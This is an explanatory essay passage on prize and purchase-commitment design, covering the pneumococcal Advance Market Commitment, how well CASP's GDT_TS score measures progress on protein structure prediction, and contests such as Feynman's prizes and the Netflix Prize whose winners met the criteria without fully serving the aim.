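The pilot targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. In *Pneumococcal Advance Market Commitment*, Cernuschi, Furrer and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for Gavi, the international body that buys vaccines for poor countries and ran the scheme, describe how a committee of 13 experts chose pneumococcus from six diseases. The committee preferred it partly because companies already had vaccines in late trials, so donors would soon see whether an AMC worked. The committee also recommended a second AMC, for malaria, that would have tested the original idea, but donors funded only the first. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007.

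Pneumococcus has many strains, called serotypes, and a vaccine protects mainly against the ones it includes. American children had been receiving a vaccine with seven serotypes since 2000, but it lacked types 1 and 5, which are common in Africa. A group convened by the WHO therefore drew up a specification, the *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, published in November 2007. It required a vaccine to cover the serotypes behind at least 60 per cent of the invasive infections in the target region, and to include types 1, 5 and 14. A vaccine could therefore meet the standard without covering the serotypes behind up to 40 per cent of those infections.

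To show efficacy, a new vaccine had to produce an immune response no worse than the response to a pneumococcal vaccine already on sale. Immune response is a proxy for protection, but a good one, because earlier trials had shown that the older vaccine prevented disease. For use in ordinary clinics, the new vaccine also had to allow a first dose by six weeks of age, require no more than three doses in a baby's first year, and keep for two years in a normal refrigerator.

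The specification still missed a problem with packaging. GSK, one of the two companies with a vaccine nearly ready, planned to sell it in two-dose vials without preservative. The WHO's rules allowed this if health workers threw away opened vials at the end of each session. According to *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned from the consultancy Dalberg, officials then worried that staff would keep the opened vials. Earlier multi-dose vaccines without preservative had come as a powder, so staff could tell them apart from vaccines that could be kept after opening, but GSK's was a liquid. The WHO asked GSK for a year-long field study in Kenya, which helped delay the vaccine in other countries by nearly a year. The worry was reasonable, but GSK complained that it had raised the matter in 2007 and received no clear answer until 2009.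 Dalberg suggested that future schemes let companies ask for a ruling before they invest in a design, which would also have helped Harrison.

Unlike a threshold prize, the AMC gave companies a reason to do better than the minimum. An executive at a vaccine company in a developing country told Dalberg that his firm was trying to exceed the specification. Countries paid the same co-payment for every vaccine, so they would choose the one that covered more serotypes.

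A specification can also go out of date. When a vaccine suppresses some serotypes, others may spread in their place, and Cernuschi and colleagues warned that this could leave companies making vaccines against the wrong ones. They reported that the designers had considered vaccines based on proteins common to nearly all pneumococci, but knew too little about them to write a profile.

### How the pilot paid for factories

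The simplest kind of AMC adds a fixed subsidy to each dose until the money runs out. This can fail badly when only one company sells the vaccine. Suppose the whole $1.5 billion had paid a top-up of $3.50 a dose, with no other conditions. A company with a factory that makes 200 million doses a year would collect $700 million a year and empty the fund in just over two years. With a factory that makes 30 million doses a year, it would collect $105 million a year and empty the fund in about 14 years.

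The company gets the whole $1.5 billion either way, so the subsidy gives it no reason to build the larger factory except to get the money sooner. If the unspent fund earns interest that eventually goes to the company, even that reason disappears. Meanwhile, most of the children go without the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues prove this result for a monopoly and find that the simple scheme works much better with intense competition, because each company then hurries to collect before its rivals.

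The pneumonia scheme had only two likely suppliers at first, so the designers tied each company's share of the fund to the annual supply it promised. They expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that signed a ten-year contract to supply *X* million doses a year would receive *X*/200 of the fund. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which earned each company 30/200 of the fund, or 15 per cent ($225 million).

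The contract capped the ordinary price at $3.50 a dose, and each company received its share as a top-up of another $3.50. At that rate, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the 300 million in the contract. The company therefore earned $7 a dose at first, while it was paying for its factory, and no more than $3.50 afterwards.

The contracts did not remove all the risk. Gavi guaranteed to buy only 13.5 million of each company's 300 million doses, equal to 45 per cent of one year's supply, spread over the first three years. Both companies told Dalberg that this guarantee was too small to affect their decisions. Most of the money for later purchases was to come from Gavi's general budget, which depended on further donations.

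### What the pilot achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. In 2018, nearly half of the children in eligible countries received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that more than 150 million children were vaccinated and about 700,000 lives were saved, a tenth of the 7 million that the donors hoped to save by 2030.

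All three economists belonged to the expert group that helped design the scheme, but they acknowledge that the 700,000 is an estimate of the vaccine's effect, and that some of those children would have received it without an AMC. They say there is no valid counterfactual, because nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, if donors had bought them in the usual way.

Their best substitute is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer babies would have been vaccinated. At three doses per baby and 0.063 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs,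 or years of healthy life lost to illness or death) averted per dose, that comes to more than 12 million DALYs averted.

This is useful evidence, but it covers only one pair of vaccines. The comparison also divides coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide, so the ratio rises faster if other countries are slow to adopt the vaccine. And Dalberg reports that around 2012 donors guaranteed to buy large amounts of rotavirus vaccine from GSK in return for a lower price, which should have narrowed the gap between the two vaccines.

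Dalberg offers another comparison that is less favourable to the AMC. In 2003, one company supplied Gavi's market with a combined vaccine against five childhood diseases. Gavi forecast that it would buy 65 million doses a year by 2010 but made no legal commitment. It bought 170 million for 2011, and by then six companies had qualified as suppliers. Gavi's reputation as a buyer seems to have been enough to attract them. However, this vaccine was simpler to make than the pneumococcal one, and its supply grew more slowly.

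The capacity rule worked, but the companies built little beyond what their contracts required. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, attributes this to forecasts that were too low. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and 23 countries had to postpone introducing the vaccine.

### Did the donors pay for something they would have got anyway?

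MSF's main objection is that the scheme did not speed up research. The evidence supports this. Pfizer's 13-serotype vaccine was in early trials by 2004, and GSK's 10-serotype vaccine reached final trials in 2005, two years before the specification. Both easily exceeded the minimum it set. Cernuschi and colleagues wrote that the scheme was never meant to be credited with the early development of these vaccines. But Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, later said it had contributed to their development, and MSF's Manica Balasegaram flatly denied this in Development Today's *MSF on Gavi's revisionist history*.

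The effect on factories is harder to judge. GSK told Dalberg that it had decided to expand its Singapore plant before the AMC began and had always counted on selling large volumes to Gavi countries. It is unclear when GSK decided how much of the plant to use for this vaccine, so the AMC may have influenced that decision. Pfizer said the AMC was important to its decisions.

The other complaint is about price. Donald Light, a sociologist, was one of 24 members of the working group that turned Kremer's idea into a plan, but he refused to sign its report, according to the Center for Global Development, which convened the group. In opposing letters to The Lancet, titled *GAVI's Advance Market Commitment* (Light, Schwalbe and El-Ziq, 2010), Light wrote that the scheme could not sustainably supply new vaccines to poor countries, while Schwalbe and El-Ziq defended it as a way to secure an adequate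 supply at a capped price. In *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, Light (2011) called the scheme "a costly kind of surplus contract" and blamed it for part of Gavi's shortage of money.

MSF thinks the designers could have set a lower price if they had known more about production costs. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82 per cent of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, the first supplier from a developing country, did not qualify until 2019 and received $75 million. Serum was reportedly ready to sell at $2 a dose, while Pfizer and GSK had lowered their price only to $2.90.

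Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest one at which a company would take part, not with the cost of making a dose. That price may be much higher, because the company has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. They also argue that paying too little is a much worse mistake than paying too much. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would have saved $1.50 a dose. If donors could avert one DALY elsewhere for $1,638, the average annual income in Gavi countries, $1.50 would avert about 0.0009 DALYs. If the companies refused, each missing dose would add about 0.061 DALYs, even after allowing for what the donors could do with the rest of the money. The second figure is 66 times the first, so the lower price was worth trying only if the chance of a refusal was below 1.5 per cent.

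The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends on the $1,638 figure. Kremer and colleagues calculate that the acceptable risk rises to 25 per cent if donors could save a DALY elsewhere for $150. The pneumococcal vaccine saved one for about $83. If the money would otherwise have gone to something equally good, the same formula gives 89 per cent, and donors should have bargained much harder. Gavi buys other vaccines that save lives cheaply, so the lower value placed on money is probably too generous to the scheme.

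Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the companies would probably have taken part for less. Dalberg's estimates suggest why the donors paid more than they needed to. The donors wanted two suppliers in case one failed, and they offered both the same terms. Dalberg estimated a 60 per cent chance that a high-cost company would join at $3.50. A low-cost company could have earned a normal return at that price without any top-up. Separate contracts might have been cheaper, but the designers decided against them to avoid appearing to favour one company.

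### Lobbying over the specification

A company that already has a product can gain more by influencing the specification than by improving the product. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for requirements that fit their own approach and rule out a rival's. The problem is worse for targets that are close to being met, because a firm with a vaccine in late trials knows which requirements would help it, while a firm with only an early idea has little to lobby for. Politicians who want a quick success may also prefer close targets.

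As precautions, the pilot's designers kept donors off the committee that chose the disease and had the WHO, not the companies, write the specification. But the committee had much better data on vaccines that were nearly ready, and the groups arguing for each disease had only about four weeks to make their case. According to Cernuschi and colleagues, some observers thought this biased the choice towards late-stage products.

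There is little sign that either company shaped the specification itself to its own advantage. The requirement to cover serotypes 1 and 5 excluded the older seven-serotype vaccine, which belonged to a company that Pfizer later bought. The clearest complaint came from Butantan, a public institute in Brazil, which thought serotype 5 unnecessarily complicated a vaccine for Brazilians. Dalberg found that Butantan had since turned to the African market, and the Indian manufacturers Dalberg interviewed did not think the required serotypes had kept them out. All of these producers were years from having a vaccine, so this is only weak evidence that the requirement did no harm.

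Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups each design an AMC for a different product and compete for the money. A group that wrote its specification around one company's expensive product would then risk losing to another group. In the pilot, donors had already set aside $1.5 billion for one disease, so the designers had more reason to get a vaccine to market than to save money.

### Later commitments

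Buyers of Covid-19 vaccines wrote much shorter specifications. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the regulator had licensed the vaccine or authorised it for emergency use. The regulator's decision was the target, so the government did not need to list the properties it required. Kremer and colleagues, who advised Gavi on Covid-19 vaccines, describe a similar $2 billion scheme in which Gavi promised manufacturers a volume of sales before their vaccines were licensed. Vaccines arrived very quickly, but governments had also spent heavily on research, and every rich country wanted to buy them, so it is hard to say how much the purchase commitments contributed.

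The pneumococcal AMC closed in 2020, and donors moved the remaining money to Covid-19. In 2024 Gavi began the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which offers up to $1.2 billion over ten years to companies that make vaccines in Africa. It pays part of the money when the WHO approves a vaccine for purchase by UN agencies and the rest on doses sold through Gavi's tenders. This combines a prize with an AMC and gives small manufacturers some money before their first large order.

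Companies have also used the idea to buy carbon removal. In 2022 the payments company Stripe and several partners set up Frontier, which committed an initial $925 million to buy permanent carbon removal by 2030. Frontier looks for methods that will store carbon for more than 1,000 years and could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne. Like the judges of XPRIZE Carbon Removal, it has to forecast which methods will become cheap. Once it signs a purchase agreement, it pays for tonnes the supplier has delivered.

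Frontier has no equivalent of the co-payment test, however. A health ministry can stop ordering a vaccine if parents don't bring their children for it, but a company that buys a tonne of carbon removal receives only a certificate and would not notice if the carbon had stayed in the air. The buyer therefore relies entirely on measurement, which is still uncertain for techniques such as spreading crushed rock on fields.

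## How well does the CASP score measure progress on protein structure?

For every protein they set, the organisers of CASP, a test of protein structure prediction held every two years, can check predictions against a structure determined in a laboratory. Chen, in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, gives this clear endpoint as one reason the problem suited a competition. A company that buys carbon removal, by contrast, may never learn whether the carbon stayed out of the air. If CASP scores still diverge from the progress they are meant to measure, careless testing is unlikely to be the cause.

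### Sequence and shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds of them. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue, and a typical chain has a few hundred. Their order is the protein's sequence, which is cheap to read from DNA. In the cell the chain folds into a shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists record a structure as a list of coordinates for the atoms, measured in ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

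Finding a protein's structure by experiment is slow. The oldest method needs a crystal of the protein, and according to Chen a single structure can take years, during which the crystallographer has no results to show. In 1994 the computational biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP to find out which computer methods, if any, could predict a protein's structure from its sequence. The aim is for biologists to learn and use a protein's shape without doing the experiment.

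### How a round works

In CASP17, the 2026 round, laboratories about to finish determining a protein's structure told the organisers, who posted its sequence but not its shape. According to CASP's call for targets, the laboratories had to hold back papers, preprints, database entries and conference material until the modelling phase was over. In return, they could co-author papers in the journal issue that reports the round. The first sequences went out in late April and the last were due by the end of July. Automatic servers typically had a few days to predict each structure, and teams of human experts had longer.

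A group may submit up to five models of each target and must mark the one it trusts most as its first choice. CASP publishes one ranking based on first choices and another based on the best of the five. A biologist who has no experiment to check against can use only the first choice, so the first-choice ranking is a better measure of progress. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that some groups had a much smaller lead when only first choices counted, because they could generate a good model but not pick it out.

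Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Under the CASP (2026) rules, assessors cannot compete in the parts they judge, and competitors may not contact them. The Board of Longitude needed a rule like this when it asked Maskelyne to test H4. Assessors may add their own measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria to show how much changing the criteria affects the results.

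Every group must also submit an abstract describing its method, or it gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. This partly solves the problem of secrecy among prize contestants, but an abstract provides much less than a working method. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the winning system at the 2020 conference but did not publish the full method until the following year.

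The blind test prevents competitors from fitting a model to the answers or tuning it through repeated submissions to a leaderboard, but they can still find a similar protein whose structure is already public. Such a structure, called a template, makes the prediction much easier, so a high score on a protein with a good template is weaker evidence of progress than the same score on one without.

### Calculating GDT_TS

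CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* describes it as the percentage of α-carbons within a threshold distance of the experimental structure. Each residue has one α-carbon, which lies on the backbone of the chain, so these atoms trace the chain's path. There are in fact four thresholds. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the largest share of α-carbons that it can bring within 1 ångström of their true positions, then repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. GDT_TS is the mean of the four percentages:

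GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Suppose a model has 60 per cent of its residues within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and 100 per cent within 8. Its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4 = 83.75.

If the same alignment of the model with the experimental structure is best for all four distance thresholds, a residue within 1 ångström of its experimental position gets full credit, one between 1 and 2 gets three-quarters, one between 2 and 4 gets half, and one between 4 and 8 gets a quarter. A residue more than 8 ångströms away gets no credit, however far away it is.

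That last feature keeps a few large errors from dominating the score, as they can with the obvious alternative, the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a model places 99 residues of a 100-residue protein perfectly but leaves the last one 50 ångströms away because the end of the chain is floppy. Its RMSD is √(50² ÷ 100) = 5 ångströms, which looks like a bad model, but its GDT_TS is 99.

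The score is misleading in the middle of its range. Neighbouring α-carbons are about 3.8 ångströms apart, so a model that put every residue where the next one should be would still have nearly all of them within 4 ångströms of their correct positions. It would score about 50 or more even though almost every position held the wrong amino acid.

The score gives no extra credit for placing a residue closer than 1 ångström, just as a threshold prize gives none for exceeding its target. It also ignores side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and differ between amino acids. Drugs mostly bind to side chains, so a model that scores 100 could still mislead a chemist about how a drug would bind.

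The CASP score can also miss the effects of small changes in a protein's sequence. In sickle-cell disease, one amino acid is altered in a chain of 146 in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The change hardly affects the path of the chain, but it makes the molecules stick together, which deforms the blood cells. A model of the normal chain would score close to 100 against the altered one. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, list the effects of mutations among the things still hard to model.

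The score's largest omissions come from comparing one model with one fixed structure. Many proteins move as they work. Haemoglobin, for example, changes shape when it takes up oxygen. Most also work with partners such as other proteins, or with small molecules called ligands, which include most drugs. GDT_TS for a single chain measures none of this, nor how the chain reached its final shape. CASP has other categories and measures for complexes and ligands. Bigler, a science writer for the US government institute that long funded CASP, notes that CASP also inspired a separate competition on predicting what proteins do.

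### Ranks and levels

CASP's *TS Analysis* ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores, not by their average GDT_TS. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's GDT_TS beat the average for that target. For complexes, CASP's *Multimer Predictions Analysis* adds z-scores for six measures, which makes it harder to win by doing well on only one.

A z-score corrects for a target's difficulty by comparing each group's score with the average, but this hides how accurate the models are. Suppose the average on one target is 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and a group scores 30. On another target the average is 93 with a standard deviation of 1, and the group scores 95. Both results have a z-score of 2, but the first model is nearly useless and the second may be as good as an experiment. Measuring the field's progress therefore requires the raw scores as well.

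### AlphaFold2 and the 2020 round

Chen puts scores before 2020 generally between the 30s and the 50s, which describes the harder proteins, since those with good templates had long been easier to predict. Scores began rising before 2020. According to CASP's call for targets, competitors first got the overall fold of most proteins right in the 2018 round, when DeepMind first entered, with the original AlphaFold.

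At CASP14 in 2020, many of the models produced by DeepMind's AlphaFold2 matched the experimental structures to within about the experiments' own margin of error. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of CASP16, shows that the median score of the best model for each target rose above 90. Moult told Chen that the result was "so close to the experimental limit, that it was just astonishing".

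It is harder to say how much credit CASP deserves. AlphaFold2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that experimenters had built up over half a century. Without that collection, even the best-designed target would have achieved little. Moult makes the more modest claim that CASP clearly showed which ideas were "duds" that people would otherwise have pursued for years. CASP also gave DeepMind a problem with a trusted judge, so the rest of the field had to take the result seriously at once. In 2024 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who works on protein design.

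### What the scores look like now

In 2024, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in CASP16. The best scores for single chains barely changed from 2022, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in the meantime. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most models now agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

Errors in the experimental structures may explain part of the remaining gap between CASP scores and 100. In recent rounds, the models have sometimes been good enough for experimenters to correct small errors in their own structures, and in CASP16 an assessor could suggest improvements to three of them. A model would have to reproduce such errors to score 100. A plateau in scores would be weak evidence on its own, because most of the successful groups use some version of AlphaFold and learn from the same public structures, which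 could also explain why they all stopped improving at the same point.

The limit also applies to most proteins but not all. The best model scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 single-chain units that the assessors evaluated, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins with at least 500 residues. The average user may also do a little worse than the headline figures, which take the best model from any group, because no single group matched that combined performance.

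Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022 and much less in 2024. The main score for contacts between chains, ICS, combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that the model found. If an interface has 50 contacts and a model predicts 60, of which 44 are right, its ICS is 2 × 44 ÷ (50 + 60) = 0.8, roughly the median for the best models in CASP16. Nobody has measured how high a perfect model would score, but the organisers think there is room to improve.

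The worst results for complexes involve antibodies. AlphaFold infers much of a protein's structure by comparing its sequence with those of its relatives in other species, since positions that tend to change together probably touch. An immune system produces new antibodies during an animal's lifetime, so an antibody and its target share no such evolutionary history. The best group in CASP16, kozakovvajda, got five of the eight antibody targets right by combining an older, physics-based method with AlphaFold. With so few targets, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

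Deep learning has not yet beaten older methods at predicting RNA structure. In CASP16, almost all RNA predictions were poor when no template existed. For target R1205, the closest model got nearly all the standard base pairs right but none of the six unusual ones, which help hold the molecule in its shape. The main obstacle may be a lack of data, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

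For ligands, the success rate depends on the threshold. Computational researchers count a prediction as a success if it places the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want it within 1 ångström. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control, had a median error of just over 1 ångström, so about half its predictions met the stricter standard. The test was also fairly easy. Drug companies supplied 228 complexes, of which 189 involved a single protein, and the Protein Data Bank already held related structures for many of them. Predictions for entirely new combinations are much worse.

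Drug designers also want to know how tightly a compound binds, and the groups in CASP16 could not predict this reliably. Their predictions were scored with Kendall's τ, which is the share of compound pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The best score was 0.42, or about 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The organisers then gave the groups the experimental structures and asked them to try again, but the predictions did not improve. This suggests that even perfect structures would not be enough to predict binding strength reliably.

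The organisers also asked groups to predict ensembles, the sets of shapes that flexible molecules take up. Among ten targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five partial successes, and groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target. In a separate test, groups tried to describe the movement of a short flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

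### Has anyone solved protein folding?

Moult, who had worked on the problem for 50 years, told Chen that it was "kind of satisfying to see someone solve" it. He has good reason to call it solved. CASP asked competitors to predict the structure of a protein chain from its sequence. They failed for a quarter of a century, and now a free server usually succeeds. The answers came from laboratories that had not yet published them, so DeepMind can't be accused of overfitting the test. Abriata and Dal Peraro, writing for biologists who use these programs, also call single-protein prediction largely solved, with barely any room to improve predictions of the backbone.

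The objection is that predicting structures is only part of what biologists meant by the protein-folding problem. Folding is a process, and AlphaFold2 predicts its end result. It doesn't show the order in which the parts of a chain come together or why some chains misfold, which matters in diseases such as Alzheimer's. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) reports that AlphaFold2's successors also don't simulate how a protein changes over time or behaves inside a cell.

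When the biochemist Christian Anfinsen originally framed the question, he assumed that a protein sequence has one folded, working shape. Biologists now know that many proteins have several, and that long stretches of others have no fixed shape. A benchmark that compares each model with a single structure relies on the same assumption, so a high score can't be evidence that the assumption is correct.

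The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what to call the problem. Predicting the backbone of a single, reasonably stable chain, the target CASP set in 1994, is close to solved, but explaining how proteins fold is a much larger problem. Scientific American took a similar view in 2026. Reporting that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, it judged that the project had largely completed its mission "by the benchmark the company chose".

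The narrower result is still very valuable. In structure prediction, the unscored qualities improved along with the scored one, at least for a while. A program can't place most α-carbons within 1 ångström by accident, and the same technology soon led to better models of complexes, which the single-chain score doesn't measure. It has worked much less well for RNA and binding strength, where there are fewer data or the physics is different.

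### Rewriting the target

When nearly every entrant passes a test, the results no longer separate the good methods from the better ones. A threshold prize can end once the sponsor pays the winner, but the CASP organisers have to set another test two years later. They have changed the test in every round since AlphaFold2.

| Round | What the organisers had learned | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
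| CASP15, 2022 | AlphaFold2 had matched experiment on many single chains | Dropped three categories, including the prediction of which residues touch; began pilots on RNA, ligands and ensembles |
| CASP16, 2024 | Complexes had improved enormously, while RNA had not | Withheld at first the number of copies of each chain in a complex; obtained drug-company data |
| CASP17, 2026 | Progress had levelled off in several areas | Asked for structures that AlphaFold3 models badly; gave immune complexes their own category; expanded the work on ensembles |

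In 2022 the assessors also stopped separating single chains with templates from those without. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), they did this because AlphaFold2 had done so well two years earlier. No single group stood out in 2022, and most of the leading groups used AlphaFold2.

The 2024 round of CASP shows how revising a target can bring it closer to the aim. In earlier rounds the organisers told competitors how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a biologist studying a new complex may not know. In 2024 they withheld this information at first. Many groups still worked out the right number for about 70 per cent of the complexes, usually by looking at related ones. The remaining complexes gave a fairer picture of what a user would face.

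In their call for CASP17 targets, the organisers told experimenters to judge a potential target by running it through AlphaFold3, and wrote that if the program "struggles, we want it". They also asked for membrane proteins, proteins of more than 1,000 residues, and proteins with few known relatives, such as those from viruses. The request for membrane proteins is slightly odd, because Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that models of them had been as accurate as models of other proteins over three rounds, though they had only 15 examples.

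A rule like this keeps the test hard but biases comparisons with AlphaFold3. Suppose AlphaFold3 and a rival program each model 70 per cent of all proteins well, and their failures are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the proteins on which AlphaFold3 fails, it will model none of them well and the rival will model 70 per cent well, although the two programs are equally good overall. In practice the bias is smaller, because most rivals build on AlphaFold and fail on many of the same proteins, and experimenters apply the rule only roughly. Still, beating AlphaFold3 in CASP17 does not show that a program is better for everyday use.

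The changes also make it harder to follow progress over time. A median of 70 on deliberately difficult proteins could represent more skill than a median of 90 on ordinary ones. Difficulty can also shift without a deliberate change, and the assessors thought that easier targets might explain part of the gain on complexes between 2022 and 2024. The organisers could correct for this by running the same few older programs on every new set, as they did with AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 in CASP16. If a fixed program's score falls by 20 points, the targets have become harder, and readers can judge the new methods by their lead over it.

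CASP obtained about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, roughly 80 a round, all from experimenters who volunteered them. The organisers admit that their new, narrower focus makes good targets harder to find, and there were only eight antibody targets in 2024.

### The 2026 results

CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups for CASP17. The organisers planned to release the assessments one day before the conference scheduled for 30 November 2026. A performance plateau in 2024 prompted the change of target, so the measure to look for is accuracy on immune complexes, RNA and ensembles.

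In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on the day of the conference, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several tasks, including single chains and immune complexes. Their information came from the supercomputer centre, one of the winners, and they give no scores. A team can come first in a ranked contest with a large advance or none, so the report does not show how much progress was made. The method is still interesting because the team ran several prediction programs side by side and then chose among their models, and choosing was one of the main weaknesses in 2024.

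### Who pays for the test

For years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid much of the cost of running CASP. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records an award of $638,990 for fiscal 2024 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. As that money ran out, Google DeepMind, the competition's most famous winner, agreed to fund CASP. CASP's website still named an NIH institute as its sponsor in November 2026, so either some public funding has returned or the notice is out of date.

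DeepMind can't see the answers because experimenters hold the unpublished structures. Outside assessors score the models, and anyone can recalculate the scores once the structures are public. A sponsor would find it very difficult to arrange a false result on a particular protein.

A sponsor could have more influence over what CASP tests. The organisers choose the categories, the assessors and the targets, and they use a DeepMind product to judge whether a target is hard enough. CASP17 also lists Jumper, of Google DeepMind, as a member of its scientific advisory board, although Scientific American reported that he had announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. So far there is no sign that this has made the test easier for AlphaFold. CASP has called for targets that AlphaFold3 fails on, which a company would be unlikely to ask for if it wanted to make its own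 program look good.

The bigger risk is probably that CASP loses its funding. DeepMind has moved its AlphaFold researchers to other work, and a company that has lost interest in protein structure has little reason to keep paying for CASP. In 2024 the competition cost NIH only about a sixteenth of the Ansari XPRIZE purse. Several companies and public funders could easily share that cost, and then no single one could end the competition by withdrawing.

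## How do competitors meet the criteria without serving the aim?

CASP's organisers can revise a target in the next round if it is no longer useful, but a funder who offers a prize once is stuck with the original wording, which competitors have good reason to read closely. Competitors may meet the criteria without serving the aim by finding an easier route than the funder imagined, building something too expensive to use, or fitting their work to the test, sometimes unintentionally. Sometimes they can do so because the test itself is wrong.

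### A motor made by hand

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman ended a talk on very small machines by offering two prizes of $1,000. One was for the first working electric motor that could be controlled from outside and, not counting the wires, fitted inside a cube 1/64 of an inch (0.4 millimetres) on each side. According to Physics Today's *Feynman's incentive prizes*, he wanted to avoid "a mess of arguments about definitions".

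Feynman's definition worked well. After the Caltech magazine Engineering and Science printed his offer, inventors kept interrupting him to show him motors that were far too big. In November 1960 William McLellan brought a microscope and showed him a motor that met every condition.

Feynman was impressed by McLellan's motor but disappointed, according to Hackaday's *Building The Feynman Motor That Fits Through A Sewing Needle’s Eye* (2025), because he had wanted somebody to invent a new way of manufacturing and McLellan was skilled enough to manage with existing methods. The size limit was meant to require a new technique, but it was not small enough to rule out a gifted craftsman. Hackaday suggests 1/100 of an inch would have been a better limit, which would have cut the permitted volume to about a quarter. Feynman still paid the prize, with a personal cheque.

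That other prize was for shrinking a page of a book to 1/25,000 of its size, so a page 15 centimetres wide would be about 6 thousandths of a millimetre across. No craftsman could do that by hand, and nobody claimed the money for a quarter of a century. Tom Newman won it by writing the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* with an electron beam, according to the American Physical Society. The harder target did require a new technique, but chipmakers had developed electron beams for their own purposes, so little of the credit belongs to the prize.

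### The winning program that Netflix left on the shelf

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings at least 10 per cent more accurately than its own. Accuracy was measured by root mean square error, which is calculated like the RMSD of a protein model but in stars, on a scale of one to five. Netflix kept two sets of ratings hidden. As Engineering and Science's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains, a public leaderboard showed teams' scores on one set, but their scores on the other, which only Netflix knew, would decide the winner.

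A combined team won the Netflix Prize in 2009 by cutting the typical error in predicted ratings from about 0.95 stars to 0.86. The winning system blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never put it into service. In a post quoted in FlowingData's *Why $1M Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012), Netflix wrote that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The company was also turning to streaming, where it could see what people watched and depended much less on star ratings.

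The contest was still useful to Netflix. After one year the leading team had reached an improvement of 8.43 per cent by combining 107 algorithms in more than 2,000 hours of work, according to Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012). Netflix put the two best of those algorithms into use. The last 1.57 points took nearly two more years and reduced the typical error by only about 0.015 of a star. But a threshold prize pays nothing for falling below the threshold, so teams merged and added models until one of them reached 10 per cent.

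Netflix judged entries to the Netflix Prize on accuracy and ignored what the programs would cost to run, although it could easily have measured that. A limit on computing time would probably have given Netflix a winning program it could use, or shown that a 10 per cent improvement in accuracy was too ambitious.

### How the best of many equal entries looks better than it is

Netflix's second hidden set also protected it against high scores that came from luck. Suppose 100 teams enter programs that each answer 80 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and the organiser tests them on the same 1,000 questions. The scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. On average the best of the 100 will score about 83.2 per cent, although it is no better than the others. One team can get the same effect by submitting 100 versions of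 its program and reporting the highest score.

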